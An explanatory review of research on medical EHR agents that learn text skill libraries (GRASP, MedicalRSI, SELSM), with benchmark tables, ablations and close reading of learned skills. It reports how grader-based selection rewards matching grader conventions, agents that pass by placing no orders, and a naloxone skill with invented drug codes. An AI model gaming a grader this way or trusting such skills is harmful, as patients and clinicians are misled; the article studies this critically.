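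The limit applies to the number of regressions, not to particular tasks, so edit B could break a task that the current library handles correctly if it repaired another. Neither the limit nor the score accounts for how serious an error is.

Checking takes most of the model calls. A round uses 534 calls on average, 411 of them for the reruns, while a round of the simple memory uses 145. With gpt-oss-120b, the gate accepted 16% of proposed edits and left the library unchanged after 36% of the batches. The accepted edits typically had a margin of three or four tasks. At the end of training, the library held about five skills totaling 5,600 tokens, less than a sixth of what the simple memory accumulated. The agent then takes the test with whichever version of the library did best on the 80 validation tasks.

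### Scores on the practised task types

Moll and colleagues compared GRASP with five other methods. Two of these, sequential memory and batch memory, are the versions of Chen and colleagues' memory described above. ExpeL keeps a list of up to 20 rules. SkillX extracts skills from successful attempts and retrieves five for each task. Evo-MedAgent stores past cases together with general lessons and retrieves the relevant ones. The table shows success rates on the 64 test tasks, which involve new patients but the same eight task types the agent had practised.

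| Model | GRASP | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.8% | 67.8% (Evo-MedAgent) |
| GPT-5.4, low reasoning effort | 85.4% | 47.4% (sequential memory) |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.9% | 47.4% (batch memory) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 71.4% | 55.2% (Evo-MedAgent) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 70.0% | 55.9% (SkillX) |

Without skills, gpt-oss-120b scored 40.6%, and with its library it completed about 31 more tasks out of 64. The other four models gained between 17.2 points (Gemini, which started at 54.2%) and 40.3 points (GPT-5.4, which started at 45.1%). These figures are averages over three or five training runs, which vary considerably, with a standard deviation of 10.4 points for GPT-5.4. Still, GRASP's lead over the best other method is at least 14 points for every model.

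In *MedicalRSI*, another team (Wang, Palangi and colleagues, 2026) ran GRASP on smaller models, using 26 kinds of task for practice, drawn from both versions of the benchmark and from new tasks of their own. GRASP raised Qwen3.5-9B from 40.8% to 54.6% on new patients and Gemma-4-E4B from 5.8% to 43.8%. These gains confirm that the method works outside the laboratory that developed it. But Qwen's gain of 13.8 points is less than a third of gpt-oss-120b's, perhaps because a small model writes worse skills or because five or so skills cannot cover 26 kinds of task.

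GRASP's advantage on the newer tasks of *MedAgentBench v2* varied by model. It raised gpt-oss-120b from 61.1% to 76.9%, ahead of ExpeL at 67.8%. Its leads were smaller with DeepSeek (30.9% against 25.3%) and Gemini (67.2% against 65.1%). With GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, which mostly failed by running out of actions, it did no better than the strongest other method, allowing for variation between runs. On FHIR-AgentBench, GRASP raised gpt-oss-120b from 51.5% to 58.2%.

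The gains may also be smaller because the new tasks are written more clearly. Chen and colleagues say these tasks leave less ambiguity about the instruction and the expected output than the original ones. A method that learns from failures has less to discover when the task already explains what output the grader accepts. No experiment tests this explanation directly. gpt-oss-120b also had less room to improve because it started 20 points higher.

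### How much the gate contributes

Moll and colleagues tested which parts of GRASP matter by removing them one at a time and running gpt-oss-120b on the original benchmark. The full version scored 88.8%, compared with 84.4% without the grouping of failures, 81.8% without the hard limit on regressions, and 80.2% when the model could add skills but not change or remove them.

Removing the gate lowered the score far more. GRASP scored 63.5% when it applied every proposed edit without testing it, and 40.1% when it also received only one proposal per batch, about the same as with no skills. To check whether the extra computation explained the gain, the researchers also ran all the usual tests but ignored the results. GRASP then scored 70.8% when the model picked an edit itself and 67.2% when an edit was picked at random.

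Moll and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from testing the edits, and that writing skills without testing them is no better than having none. The second claim has weaker support. It relies on the 40.1% score, which comes from the version with a single proposal per batch. With up to four proposals per batch, untested edits raised the model's score from 40.6% to 63.5%, almost half of the full gain. Writing down lessons from failures therefore helps on this benchmark if the model writes enough of them, and testing the edits roughly doubles the benefit.

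Untested skills can still make an agent worse. In a preliminary experiment by Wang and colleagues, a small model wrote instructions from its own failures in every round of training, and the researchers compared the agent's performance with and without them. In the first five rounds, 29% of the instructions made the agent worse. The share fell to 16% in the last five rounds, as the model improved. The researchers had to run the agent with the instructions to find out which ones were harmful.

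Since any method could test its lessons in this way, Moll and colleagues gave the same gate to the five other methods. They did so first with one proposal at a time, then with up to four as in GRASP:

| Method | No gate | Gate, one proposal | Gate, up to four proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential memory | 41.2% | 45.6% | 49.2% |
| Batch memory | 34.4% | 49.4% | 62.2% |
| ExpeL | 49.1% | 52.2% | 55.9% |
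| SkillX | 53.1% | 57.5% | 55.9% |
| Evo-MedAgent | 67.8% | 69.4% | 55.7% |
| GRASP | 40.1% | 73.4% | 88.8% |

The gate with one proposal improved every method by 1.6 to 15 points, but only on task types that the agent had practised. All five methods still scored well below GRASP. Moll and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to GRASP's small library, in which the model can revise and delete skills. Revising and deleting cannot be the main reason, because the version of GRASP that can only add skills scored 80.2%, still 18 points above the best of the other methods with four proposals. The library's small size and the fixed format of a skill, which states when it applies and gives an example, are better candidates, but none of the experiments removes either.

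### Why passing or failing selects for the grader's preferences

The gate keeps an edit only if the edit increases the number of tasks the agent passes. Whether the edit also improves the agent's clinical decisions depends on how well the grader's checks match what is good for the patient.

Skills that improve the benchmark score would often help real patients too. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that has to replace magnesium if the latest result from the past 24 hours is low. The agent reads a result from three days earlier and fails to place an order that the patient needs. A skill that tells the agent to check the date of each result would pass the gate because it corrects the score, and it would also help a real patient.

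Other sensible skills have no effect on the score. Suppose the model proposed checking a patient's kidney function before ordering potassium, which most doctors would approve of. The potassium grader gives no credit for this, so the edit's net gain would be zero at best, and GRASP would reject it because the rule requires a gain above zero. The extra search would also use one of the agent's eight actions, which could cause a failure on a longer task.

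In some cases the gate would select against good medical practice. With a skill for dividing a potassium dose of 100 milliequivalents, or for calling a doctor first, the agent would fail tasks it had previously passed, and the gate would count these failures as regressions. In the heparin task of *MedAgentBench v2*, the gate would favour a skill that follows the grader's convention, although following it on a live server would normally leave the duplicate order active.

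The model may propose skills for good medical reasons, but the gate retains only those that raise the score. Over ten rounds with up to four proposals each, this selection makes the library reflect whatever the grader rewards. This can happen even if the model never cheats or takes the grader into account.

An agent's skills also depend on which attempts fail, because the model writes skills only about attempts that the grader marked wrong. Warner and colleagues ran several models on the original tasks with the newer tools and classified the cases in which two models' results disagreed. In 72.9% of the classified cases, the problem was a wrong reference to the patient. An agent that learns from such failures will mostly learn how to refer to patients in that system. This skill is operational, but it matters for safety because an order in the wrong chart can do serious harm.

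Medical knowledge is probably not the main thing that a skill adds. Wang and colleagues had different models write skills for the same agent, Qwen3.5-9B. With skills written by OpenAI's much larger GPT-6.1-Sol, the agent solved 53.6% of the test tasks of the practised kinds. It solved 63.1% with skills written by a second copy of Qwen3.5-9B, which had been trained with a reward whenever a skill raised the agent's score. The small model is unlikely to know more medicine than GPT-6.1-Sol, so its advantage must come from what it learned from the reward, which could be what the grader accepts, the agent's particular weaknesses, or both.

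The same experiments show how an average score can hide a clinically important bias against placing orders. Many tasks require an order only if a result is abnormal, so an agent that never orders anything passes whenever the result is normal. Using skills written by the trained writer, the agent solved 82.0% of the tasks that needed no order but only 42.4% of those that needed one. When a type of task required orders for some patients, the agent placed none for any patient in 28.6% of cases.

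When Wang and colleagues then chose the skill whose results agreed most with the majority, without using a grader, the share of such cases rose to 34.4%. Attempts that do nothing easily agree with one another. The full *MedicalRSI* system also trains the agent, using a reward that gives patients who need an order the same weight as those who don't, and its share was 0.7%. GRASP's 36 tasks are balanced between past passes and past failures, which does not guarantee a balance between patients who need an order and patients who don't.

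Selection is riskier when the reference answers are wrong, and in medical benchmarks they often are. For *ClinicalBench* (2026), a set of questions about hospital records, an emergency physician reviewed 241 graded answers and rated 44% of the reference answers as fully correct and 29.5% as outright wrong. An AI-assisted audit of MedCalc, a benchmark of medical calculations, flagged 279 of 1,047 test answers as likely errors, according to *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025).

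MedAgentBench's reference answers are probably more reliable, because programs compute them from the chart. But the same program grades all 30 versions of a task, so any mistake in it is systematic. Scattered errors do little harm to a skill library, since no single skill can reproduce them all, but an agent could raise its score by learning a systematic one. In *ClinicalBench*, for example, software had confused orders placed during the hospital stay with the medications prescribed at discharge, and none of the reference answers about changes was fully correct.

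### The gate receives outcomes, not answers

GRASP does not simply copy the answer key. The gate receives only a pass or a fail for each of the 36 tasks, so it has no potassium value or expected dose to put into a skill. The 36 tasks also come from outside the batch that prompted the edit, so a skill containing the answer for one patient in that batch would not help with the patients in the gate's tasks, and the gate would reject it for lack of gain.

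The model that writes the skills has access to the test answers, so they could still enter the skills that way, though Moll and colleagues audited the learned libraries and found no test answers stated as rules. Other researchers have prevented this by withholding the answers from the skill-writer. In *CoEvoSkills* (2026), the skill-writer develops skills against tests written by a separate model. When a skill passes those but fails the real, hidden test, the writer is told only that it failed, so it cannot tailor the skill to the test's contents. In *MedicalRSI*, the writer receives information about which attempts failed and how much partial credit they earned, but never a reference answer or the grader's checks. Its skills still raised scores substantially, so large gains do not depend on access to the answers.

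Hiding the answers prevents memorization, but skills are still selected for matching what the grader accepts. Two such rules are that a missing pair of averages must be written as (-1, -1) and that potassium goes into one undivided order. Both apply to every patient. A writer that has never seen an answer can propose either rule, and the gate will keep it because it works on patients outside the batch. A skill can therefore generalize across patients even if it only describes the grader's requirements.

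A gate could also examine what a skill recommends. *When Self-Evolution Backfires* (2026) describes such a gate for agents in general. It checks a skill's format and compares the agent's results on held-out tasks with and without the skill. A language model then checks for invented facts, contradictions with existing skills and unsafe operations. It might flag a single dose of 100 milliequivalents. The gate also admits skills that leave the score unchanged, so the kidney check could pass. But a later stage uses task results to remove skills that do not help the library as a whole, and it would probably remove the kidney check.

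Chen and colleagues want physicians to verify that an agent is learning the right behaviour and not "amplifying spurious heuristics". They want each memory to be traceable to the correction that produced it. A physician could keep the kidney check in the library even though it earns no points.

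## What the learned skills say

Learned skills are plain text, so anyone can read a skill library to see how much medicine it contains. Moll and colleagues print two clinical skills that GRASP learned, and Chen and colleagues print one of their agent's memories. All three mix several kinds of content. Some lines explain how to use the interface, including which requests to send and in what order. Others give identifiers for patients, tests and drugs, or the answer format the grader requires. A line counts as medicine here if it would still be true of the patient after the hospital changed its software.

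### Looking up the patient

GPT-5.4 wrote the first skill while practising on MedAgentBench. An agent using this skill searches for the patient by MRN, reads the server's id for that patient from the reply, and uses that id in every later search and order.

| Part of the skill | Kind of content |
|---|---|
| Find the patient's server id from the MRN before doing anything else | Identifier |
| Keep the leading "S" of the MRN | Identifier |
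| Put the id in the subject field of every new order | Interface |
| Wait for the reply to one request before sending the next | Interface |
| Do not look up the same patient twice | Interface |

None of this is medicine, but it is good advice on any FHIR server where the MRN and the server id differ.

On MedAgentBench itself, the skill probably helps because it warns against writing a patient search, a laboratory search and a final answer on one line, before the first reply has arrived. The test program expects one action per round, so an agent that does this fails whether it uses the MRN or the server id. The skill also lists filing an order for "Patient/UNKNOWN" as a mistake. Replacing the MRN with the server id should rarely change a result, because the benchmark's published examples use the MRN directly in the patient field.

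The skill's procedure takes the first patient in the server's reply, but a hospital would want a more careful lookup. Nurses and doctors normally check a second detail, such as the date of birth, because people mistype medical record numbers (MRNs) and two hospitals in a network can issue the same one. MedAgentBench has only 100 patients, and the first match for an MRN should always be the right person. No attempt fails for lack of a second check, so GRASP has no such failure to learn from.

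### A missing HbA1c result

The memory from *MedAgentBench v2* is a one-sentence instruction for ordering a new HbA1c test if the last one is over a year old. The agent is to "treat no existing HbA1C result as equivalent to >1 year old", return [-1] and create a ServiceRequest with LOINC code 4548-4 before finishing.

The [-1] is there for the grader, the ServiceRequest is part of the interface, and the LOINC code is an identifier. The agent didn't need to learn any of these. Chen and colleagues print a plan the agent wrote for this task without the memory, which already contains the [-1] and the correct code. The only new information is what to do when the chart has no result.

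Whether that counts as medicine depends on the patient. Doctors usually repeat the HbA1c test at least twice a year in people with diabetes, so a missing result is a good reason to order one for them, but not for a healthy 25-year-old with a broken ankle. The memory mentions neither diabetes nor age, so it is closer to a rule for reading an instruction than for treating a patient. It gives sensible results only because the clinician who typed the instruction presumably had a reason to ask about HbA1c.

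Treating a missing result as an old one would be riskier for other tests, such as the follow-up CT scan in the kidney cancer task. If the chart contains no scan, the patient may have had one at another hospital. An agent that ordered another could expose the patient to unnecessary radiation and contrast dye, whereas an unnecessary HbA1c test only requires a small blood sample.

The memory also affected the agent's explanations. For a patient with no results, the agent wrote that the instruction called for a new test "if there are no lab results". That clause came from the memory, not the instruction, so a doctor who read only the explanation would think the requester had asked for the test.

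### Naloxone for patients on opioids

The naloxone skill looks the most like medicine. gpt-oss-120b wrote it while practising on the v2 tasks, and its main rule is that every active order for an opioid painkiller must have a matching prescription for naloxone.

The sample instruction that Chen and colleagues print already contains this rule, so the model did not work it out from its failures. The skill adds a procedure.

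| Part of the skill | Kind of content |
|---|---|
| Every active opioid order needs a matching naloxone prescription | Medicine, from the task |
| Order naloxone only if the patient has none | Medicine, from the task |
| Five codes for opioids and one for naloxone | Identifiers |
| The search for medication orders and the fields of a new order | Interface |
| Ignore completed orders and orders entered in error | Interface, with clinical consequences |
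| Finish with one of three set messages | Answer format |

The rule is reasonable, though less nuanced than official advice. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advises clinicians in its 2022 guideline on prescribing opioids for pain to offer naloxone with opioids, particularly to patients at higher risk of an overdose. These include patients who have overdosed before, have a substance use disorder, take at least 50 morphine milligram equivalents a day, or also take benzodiazepines.

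The CDC guideline and the skill are largely the same on who should have naloxone available, but they differ on how the patient gets it. The guideline calls for a clinician to assess the risk, discuss it with the patient and offer the drug, while the skill has the agent check a list and file an order. The agent doesn't look for benzodiazepines or a past overdose, or add up the daily dose.

The settings also differ. The CDC wrote its guideline for outpatients and excluded end-of-life care, while the v2 tasks simulate a hospital ward. Ward staff can give naloxone by injection, so a nasal spray matters mostly when the patient goes home. The word "every" in the rule also covers dying patients on morphine, but many doctors would not want an automatic naloxone order for them because the drug reverses pain relief along with the overdose.

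The order is incomplete. The task's context specifies a 4 mg nasal spray, but the order in the skill contains only the word "Naloxone" and a code, with no separate dose, form or directions for use. The FHIR standard doesn't require a dose in a MedicationRequest, so a server might well accept the order, and a pharmacist would have to call someone to ask what was intended. The skill passed GRASP's testing in this form, so the missing dose evidently didn't make the agent fail enough tasks for the skill to be rejected.

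The agent must end with one of three messages: that it found no active opioid orders, that the existing orders have matching naloxone, or that it created a naloxone order. It has no message for a failed search or for a drug it could not identify. MedAgentBench accepts every readable order, so an agent in training never has a rejected order to report. The skill also copies the task's list of opioids, which omits methadone, so the agent would report no active opioid orders for a patient who takes only methadone.

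Some of the skill's instructions conflict. Its description and final checks require an order to be active, but the procedure also accepts drafts and orders on hold. The skill lists searching without a drug code as a common mistake, yet its first step fetches all the patient's medication orders without one. On a long chart, the server returns these orders in pages, and the procedure has no step for fetching the next page. If an existing naloxone order is on the second page, the agent will order naloxone again. This task is one of the two on which GPT-5.4 kept running out of actions while paging through results.

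### The drug codes

The procedure depends on six RxNorm codes. It assigns 860975 to hydromorphone, 860976 to oxycodone, 860977 to fentanyl, 860978 to hydrocodone, 860979 to morphine and 860980 to naloxone.

In the actual RxNorm vocabulary, 860975 is the diabetes drug metformin in 500 mg extended-release tablets, according to NDCList, a directory that matches RxNorm codes to packaged products. The skill's code for fentanyl is the brand-name version of the same tablet, according to AutoICD API's *Glucophage XR 24 HR 500 MG Extended Release Oral Tablet*. The next number after the skill's six, 860981, is also metformin, at 750 mg, according to NDCList's *RxNorm 860981 NDC Crossover*. At least two of the six labels are therefore wrong, and the other codes may well be for metformin products too.

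Even if its codes were correct, a list with one code per opioid would miss many orders, because RxNorm has a separate code for each strength and form of a drug. The US National Library of Medicine, which maintains RxNorm, gives "Naproxen 250 MG Oral Tablet" as an example entry. Oxycodone comes in many strengths, as both short-acting and long-acting tablets, so an agent would need a long list of codes or a search by ingredient.

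Metformin is a common drug. NCATS, a US government research centre, calls it the most widely used treatment for type 2 diabetes. An agent that followed the skill literally on a hospital's real records would therefore meet these codes often. Suppose it checked three patients, none of whom has naloxone:

| Active orders | What the agent finds | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metformin, code 860975 | "Hydromorphone" | Orders naloxone | Unnecessary order |
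| Hydromorphone, under its real code | No opioids | Reports that there are no active opioid orders | Patient goes without naloxone |
| Both drugs | "Hydromorphone", from the metformin order | Orders naloxone | Right order for the wrong reason |

Naloxone does very little in someone who has taken no opioids, so the first patient's order mostly wastes money and a pharmacist's time. The second patient is in danger, because they take a strong opioid and the agent has reported that there is nothing to worry about. A doctor who had delegated this check would have little reason to look again.

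If 860980 is also a metformin code, as the neighbouring codes suggest, the naloxone order would list naloxone in its text but metformin in its code. Software that dispensed by code would then prepare more metformin for a patient who may already be taking it.

A capable model might not follow the skill so literally. Medication orders usually contain the drug's name as well as its code, and a model that read "metformin" next to 860975 could recognize the mistake. But the skill emphasizes codes, and it lists matching naloxone by free text instead of by an exact code as a common failure.

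### Where the codes came from

Moll and colleagues warn that the codes come from the benchmark's "FHIR fixture", the test data on its server, and that the skill captures this local scheme instead of the real RxNorm vocabulary. If so, the skill's codes would be wrong on any system other than the benchmark's.

The published task makes this explanation doubtful. Its context gives only the drugs' names, in the order hydromorphone, oxycodone, fentanyl, hydrocodone, morphine and naloxone nasal spray. The skill lists the same drugs in the same order, numbered consecutively from 860975 to 860980. The benchmark's charts come from real Stanford patients, and real codes for six different drugs are unlikely to run consecutively in the order the prompt lists them. More likely, gpt-oss-120b made the numbers up, starting from one that looked like an RxNorm code and counting upwards. Someone could also have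 added orders with made-up codes to the server for these tasks. Searching the server for the six numbers would show whether the model invented them.

If the model did invent the codes, GRASP's testing failed to remove them, possibly for several reasons. An agent that searches for codes that don't exist will find no opioids and order nothing, which is correct for every patient who doesn't need naloxone. The agent may also have ignored the codes and recognized the drugs by name. And since the task gives no code for naloxone, the grader probably doesn't require a particular one, so an order labelled "Naloxone" could pass with any code.

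The printed skill is also a revision. GRASP tests each revision as a whole on 36 tasks of eight types, so only four or five tasks involve naloxone. The revision could have passed because of a useful change elsewhere in the text, such as the instruction to ignore completed orders, even if the codes did not help.

If the codes come from the server, a hospital reusing the library could repair that part of the skill by substituting its own codes. If the model invented them, a library can contain false statements that benchmark testing does not expose, and someone has to check each factual claim against an outside source. To make review easier, Moll and colleagues gave each skill a version number and a record of the edit that produced it. The record shows when an edit entered the library and how it scored, but a reviewer would still need to look up 860975 to learn that it is the code for metformin.

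### The audit for leaked answers

Moll and colleagues also checked whether the model that wrote the skills had copied expected answers into them. They compared all 106 libraries from their experiments with the reference answers for the practice, validation and test tasks, including task types the agent had not practised. They searched each section of a skill separately, because a value in a rule matters more than the same value in an example.

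The learned skills contain 30 values from particular practice tasks, 29 timestamps and one medical record number. Each appears in an example, such as a sample date showing the right format, and none is stated as a rule. The only matches with the validation and test answers are four general constants, including a calcium unit conversion factor and a potassium reference range. An agent could know these without having seen any answers.

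This is good evidence that the gains do not come from memorized answers. But the audit was not designed to check whether the skills are true. It would not flag the metformin codes, which are not the answer to any task, or a learned convention such as writing -1 for missing data.

Several of the flagged values came from skills about formats. One requires every date to include a time zone, and another specifies the form of the agent's final call. Moll and colleagues say the skills encode such facts about the environment's "I/O contract", the agreed form of its inputs and outputs.

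They describe the naloxone skill the same way, even though it names drugs. They think anyone who reads the two clinical skills as "drafts of clinical decision rules" misunderstands what GRASP learned. This is why they warn that the skills are tuned to a benchmark, and they add that a hospital would need a clinician to review each one before use.

The skills that GRASP learned outside medicine support this reading. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, it learned to clean a spatula before putting it in a drawer if the instruction mentions cleaning. On a database benchmark, it learned to turn text such as "23,3%" into a number before adding it up. The patient-lookup skill, like the spatula skill, is a step that must come before the final one for the attempt to succeed. GRASP learned all three skills from repeated failures and a pass-or-fail signal, and needed no medical knowledge.

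Still, the printed skills are a small sample. Moll and colleagues chose them by hand to illustrate the format and do not claim they are typical. At about five skills per library, the 106 libraries would hold roughly 500, and some of the others may contain more medical knowledge. A skill that includes the potassium reference range, for example, has at least one fact a doctor would use.

### Skills without names and numbers

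In *Empowering Locally Deployable Medical Agent via State Enhanced Logical Skills*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) think that skills learned on MedAgentBench can capture something more general. They focus on the many hospitals that cannot send patient data to an outside company and can only run models of modest size on their own computers. These models make many mistakes with record systems, and a model trained for one hospital may fail at another because each has its own server addresses, drug lists and protocols.

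The paper argues that patients and identifiers change from task to task, but the underlying order of work does not. To prescribe a drug, for example, the agent verifies the patient's identity, checks for allergies, looks up the hospital's drug list and then submits the order. The paper calls this "clinical operational logic" and describes it as finite and consistent enough for an agent to store and reuse.

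Their method, SELSM (State-Enhanced Logical-Skill Memory), collects this logic in three steps.

1. The agent attempts each training task three times on a simulated record system, with some randomness so that the attempts differ.
2. A larger model, DeepSeek V3.2, judges every step of every attempt. For a correct step, it writes down why the step was right, and for an incorrect one, it writes a correction. The notes must not contain patient identifiers, server addresses or numerical values taken from a particular attempt. Each has a scenario, a general rule, an example and an error to avoid.
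3. When the agent works on a new task, the program finds the most relevant note before each decision and adds it to the prompt.

The third step deals with a problem that the researchers call state polysemy: the same situation can arise in very different tasks. A successful search might be the end of a lookup or the start of a prescription. The program therefore first selects the five stored tasks whose instructions are most similar to the current one. Among the steps of those five, it then picks the one whose history is closest to the agent's own. It measures similarity by turning each text into a list of numbers, φ, and calculating

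similarity(a, b) = φ(a) · φ(b) / (‖φ(a)‖ ‖φ(b)‖),

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. The program ignores any step that scores below 0.9.

Yang and colleagues tested three open models on all 300 original tasks and compared SELSM with ExpeL and with A-Mem, which stores past attempts in more detail. The table gives success rates.

| Model | No memory | A-Mem | ExpeL | SELSM |
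|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48.7% | 47.7% | 58.0% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 51.3% | 24.0% | 58.0% | 60.3% |
| GLM4-32B | 23.7% | 19.7% | 20.7% | 51.0% |

The main result is a gain of 22.67 points for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a large improvement for a model that a hospital could run itself. A-Mem, the method that kept the most detail, made all three models worse, which also fits the argument for abstraction. Yang and colleagues think it retrieved memories that shared words with the current task but were irrelevant to it.

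Another advantage of SELSM over GRASP as a source of general skills is that the benchmark's grader does not decide which notes to keep, so they are not selected directly to satisfy it. Instead, a judge labels each step using the history of the attempt and the agent's latest action. The notes can therefore only be as good as the judge. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's biases could enter the memory unnoticed and that they have no independent check for them.

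### Whether abstraction removes the conventions

If SELSM's rule were applied to the three items above, the naloxone skill would lose its six codes. This would be an improvement because it would also remove the metformin error. The skill would keep the order without a dose and the three set messages. The patient-lookup skill would barely change, since it is already about patients in general. The HbA1c memory would become a rule to treat a missing test as an old one, report that the value is missing and place an order before finishing. Because the rule would no longer name the test, the agent could also apply it to the CT scan.

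Removing names and values eliminates most of the identifiers but leaves the conventions of the interface and the grader. Some of SELSM's skill categories, such as "API Protocol" and "Parameter Mapping", are about the interface by definition. Others, such as temporal reasoning, would be useful in any hospital, and one category covers safety checks.

Much of the gain seems to have come from operating the system better. Without SELSM, Qwen3-30B-A3B failed to finish 15% of the tasks, nearly always because it sent an invalid request. With SELSM, it finished all of them. The share of tasks it finished with a wrong answer fell less, from 36.3% to 28.7%. In net terms, about two thirds of the 22.67-point gain therefore corresponds to the drop in unfinished tasks. The remaining third could include better reasoning about patients, but also better answer formats.

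Yang and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. Without the general rules, which are supposed to hold the reusable logic, the score fell only from 71.3% to 68.3%. The small drop may understate the rules' value, because the rest of a note can convey the same idea. Without the two-stage search, the score fell to 56.7%, and success on tasks that only required looking something up fell to 41.3%, below the 52.7% that the model achieved with no notes. Notes from the wrong kind of task apparently lowered performance, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the notes contain widely applicable logic.

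None of these experiments tests abstraction on its own. That would require running SELSM with the names and values left in, and A-Mem differs from SELSM in too many other ways to serve as that comparison. One result points in the opposite direction. On tasks that required writing to the record, Qwen3-32B did better with ExpeL (59.3%) than with SELSM (54.0%). Yang and colleagues suggest that writing an order may benefit more from a concrete template than from a general rule, which makes sense because a server requires the exact field and code.

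The allergy check in their prescription example is also hard to learn from MedAgentBench, which has no function for searching allergies and no separate allergy records in its charts. Skipping the check would not lower an agent's score. The judge could still write such a step from its own medical knowledge, but the scores would not be evidence of whether the step was any good.

Yang and colleagues ran every experiment in a single simulated environment and describe use across institutions as a hypothesis that still needs testing at several sites. To put SELSM into practice, they propose that each hospital have its own experts write typical requests, let the agent practise on a local simulator and use the resulting skills. The method for producing skills would carry over between hospitals, but the skills themselves would stay local. Moll and colleagues take a similar view, regarding a library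 as knowledge about one environment.

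## Where the skills carry over and where they break

If a skill library is knowledge about one environment, such as how to write requests for one server, it should stop helping when the agent moves to a server that doesn't accept the same requests. Medical knowledge should carry over further. Low potassium endangers the heart in every hospital, so an agent that had learned when to replace potassium should do better on any FHIR record.

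### Moving a library to another benchmark

Moll and colleagues ran a version of this test. They used GRASP, which tries out each new skill before keeping it, to build a skill library for gpt-oss-120b on each of three medical benchmarks. They then tested each library unchanged on the other two. As a control, they did the same with a library from DBBench, a benchmark of ordinary database queries. The table shows success rates on each benchmark's test tasks.

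| Library learned on | MedAgentBench | MedAgentBench v2 | FHIR-AgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No library | 40.6% | 61.1% | 51.5% |
| MedAgentBench | 88.8% | 78.1% | 47.2% |
| MedAgentBench v2 | 51.6% | 76.9% | 45.7% |
| FHIR-AgentBench | 45.3% | 67.2% | 58.2% |
| DBBench | 38.5% | 57.8% | 48.3% |

The MedAgentBench library raised the v2 score by 17 points, slightly more than the 15.8 points that v2's own library added. But MedAgentBench has no tasks about opioids, catheters or thyroid tests, so the agent had no failures on those topics to learn from. Most of what gpt-oss-120b needed to learn for v2 was therefore probably not specific to v2's medical topics.

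The v2 library added only 11 points on the original benchmark, compared with 48 from that benchmark's own library. The original instructions leave more unstated, and an agent that practises on the clearer v2 tasks does not encounter those gaps.

On FHIR-AgentBench, every imported library lowered the score. Moll and colleagues explain that a library written for one set of calls produces malformed calls when used with another. In MedAgentBench, the agent writes GET followed by a web address. In FHIR-AgentBench, the agent gives a retrieval tool a resource type and a patient id, processes the results in Python and answers in free text. A skill that dictates the wording of a GET request is therefore wrong for FHIR-AgentBench, even if the search it describes is sensible.

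Some skills would fail on FHIR-AgentBench even if every call were well formed. The naloxone skill looks for a drug's code inside the medication order, but in the famotidine question that Lee and colleagues analyse, the drug's details are in a linked resource. An agent that followed the naloxone skill on such a chart would miss any opioids and get no error message.

### How much the table can prove

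The results vary a lot between training runs. If each figure is an average of five runs, the 17-point gain on v2 is about four times its standard error, a measure of how far chance could shift the result. The 4.3-point loss that the MedAgentBench library caused on FHIR-AgentBench, three or four questions out of 80, is only 1.4 times its standard error. The database library lowered the score on the same questions by 3.2 points, so part of the loss may come from filling the prompt with irrelevant instructions of any kind.

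The interface explanation fits the results for the FHIR-AgentBench library less well. This library raised the v2 score from 61.1% to 67.2%, although the two benchmarks use different calls. The gain is also about 1.4 times its standard error, so it counts as evidence if the loss on FHIR-AgentBench does. The library also helped on the original MedAgentBench and on the task types that Moll and colleagues had kept out of training in both versions. The database library helped on none of these.

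The library may contain knowledge of how FHIR organizes data, such as which resource type holds a laboratory result and how to select results by date. This knowledge would help on any FHIR server, whatever form the calls take. It would still be operational skill, but more portable than knowing how to word a request. Medical knowledge is an unlikely explanation, because FHIR-AgentBench's questions require so little of it.

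The losses on FHIR-AgentBench could also hide useful knowledge. Moll and colleagues note that when an agent uses an imported library, a single rejected call ends the attempt. An agent may know exactly which result it needs and still score zero. As a simplification, suppose that the agent's calls never fail without a library. With one, its score is

score = (1 − *r*) × *s*,

where *r* is the share of attempts that end in a rejected call and *s* is the success rate on the rest. A score of 47.2% is what we would see if the library taught the agent nothing useful (*s* = 51.5%) and 8% of attempts ended in a rejected call. We would see the same score if the library raised success to 60% and 21% of attempts ended that way. In the second case, a gain of 8.5 points has transferred, but the table shows a loss.

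There is better evidence that familiarity with the server raises scores on FHIR-AgentBench. In *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)*, Knorr, Müller and colleagues (2026) trained the small open model Qwen3-8B on the benchmark. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights to make rewarded answers more likely, so it is a different method from writing skills for a model. Qwen3-8B's score on 424 questions rose from 19.7% to 76.7%. GLM-5, which has about 90 times as many parameters, scored 58.7% without such training.

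Knorr and colleagues conclude that open models had lacked "not capacity but specialization", and that their model learned the server's conventions by repeatedly querying it and correcting its own mistakes. The model first learned to answer that no record exists, the easiest way to earn a reward because about a quarter of the questions have an empty answer. Later it learned to find and process data. Training improved more than consistency, since the share of questions the model answered correctly at least once in five attempts rose from 47.2% to 79.7%.

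The training and test questions concern patients on the same server, so the result does not show how the model would perform at another hospital. Knorr and colleagues point out that two FHIR sites can record the same clinical fact in different resource types, in different fields or under different codes. FHIR's designers allowed this variation because hospitals would not adopt the standard otherwise.

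### An experiment that would separate medicine from interface

The benchmarks in the table differ in their calls, data, tasks and graders all at once. A better experiment would change the medicine and the interface separately. Researchers could train a library on MedAgentBench and then test the agent with and without it under three conditions:

| Test condition | If the library holds interface knowledge | If it holds medical knowledge |
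|---|---|---|
| Same interface, new medicine | Gain | No gain |
| New interface, same medicine | No gain, or a loss | Gain |
| New interface, new medicine | No gain | No gain |

To test the skills on new medical content, the researchers would keep the server, calls and answer format the same, but write tasks about conditions the agent had never practised. The prompt would state the protocol, as MedAgentBench's prompts do, because the library could not be expected to contain it.

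The new interface would keep the same patients and correct treatment but change what differs between real hospitals. It could rename the tools, replace standard codes with local ones, move drug names into linked resources and require answers in another form. The prompt would leave out the clinical rule, because an agent given the rule could order the right dose of potassium without having learned anything about potassium. An agent whose library contained the rule would then have an advantage.

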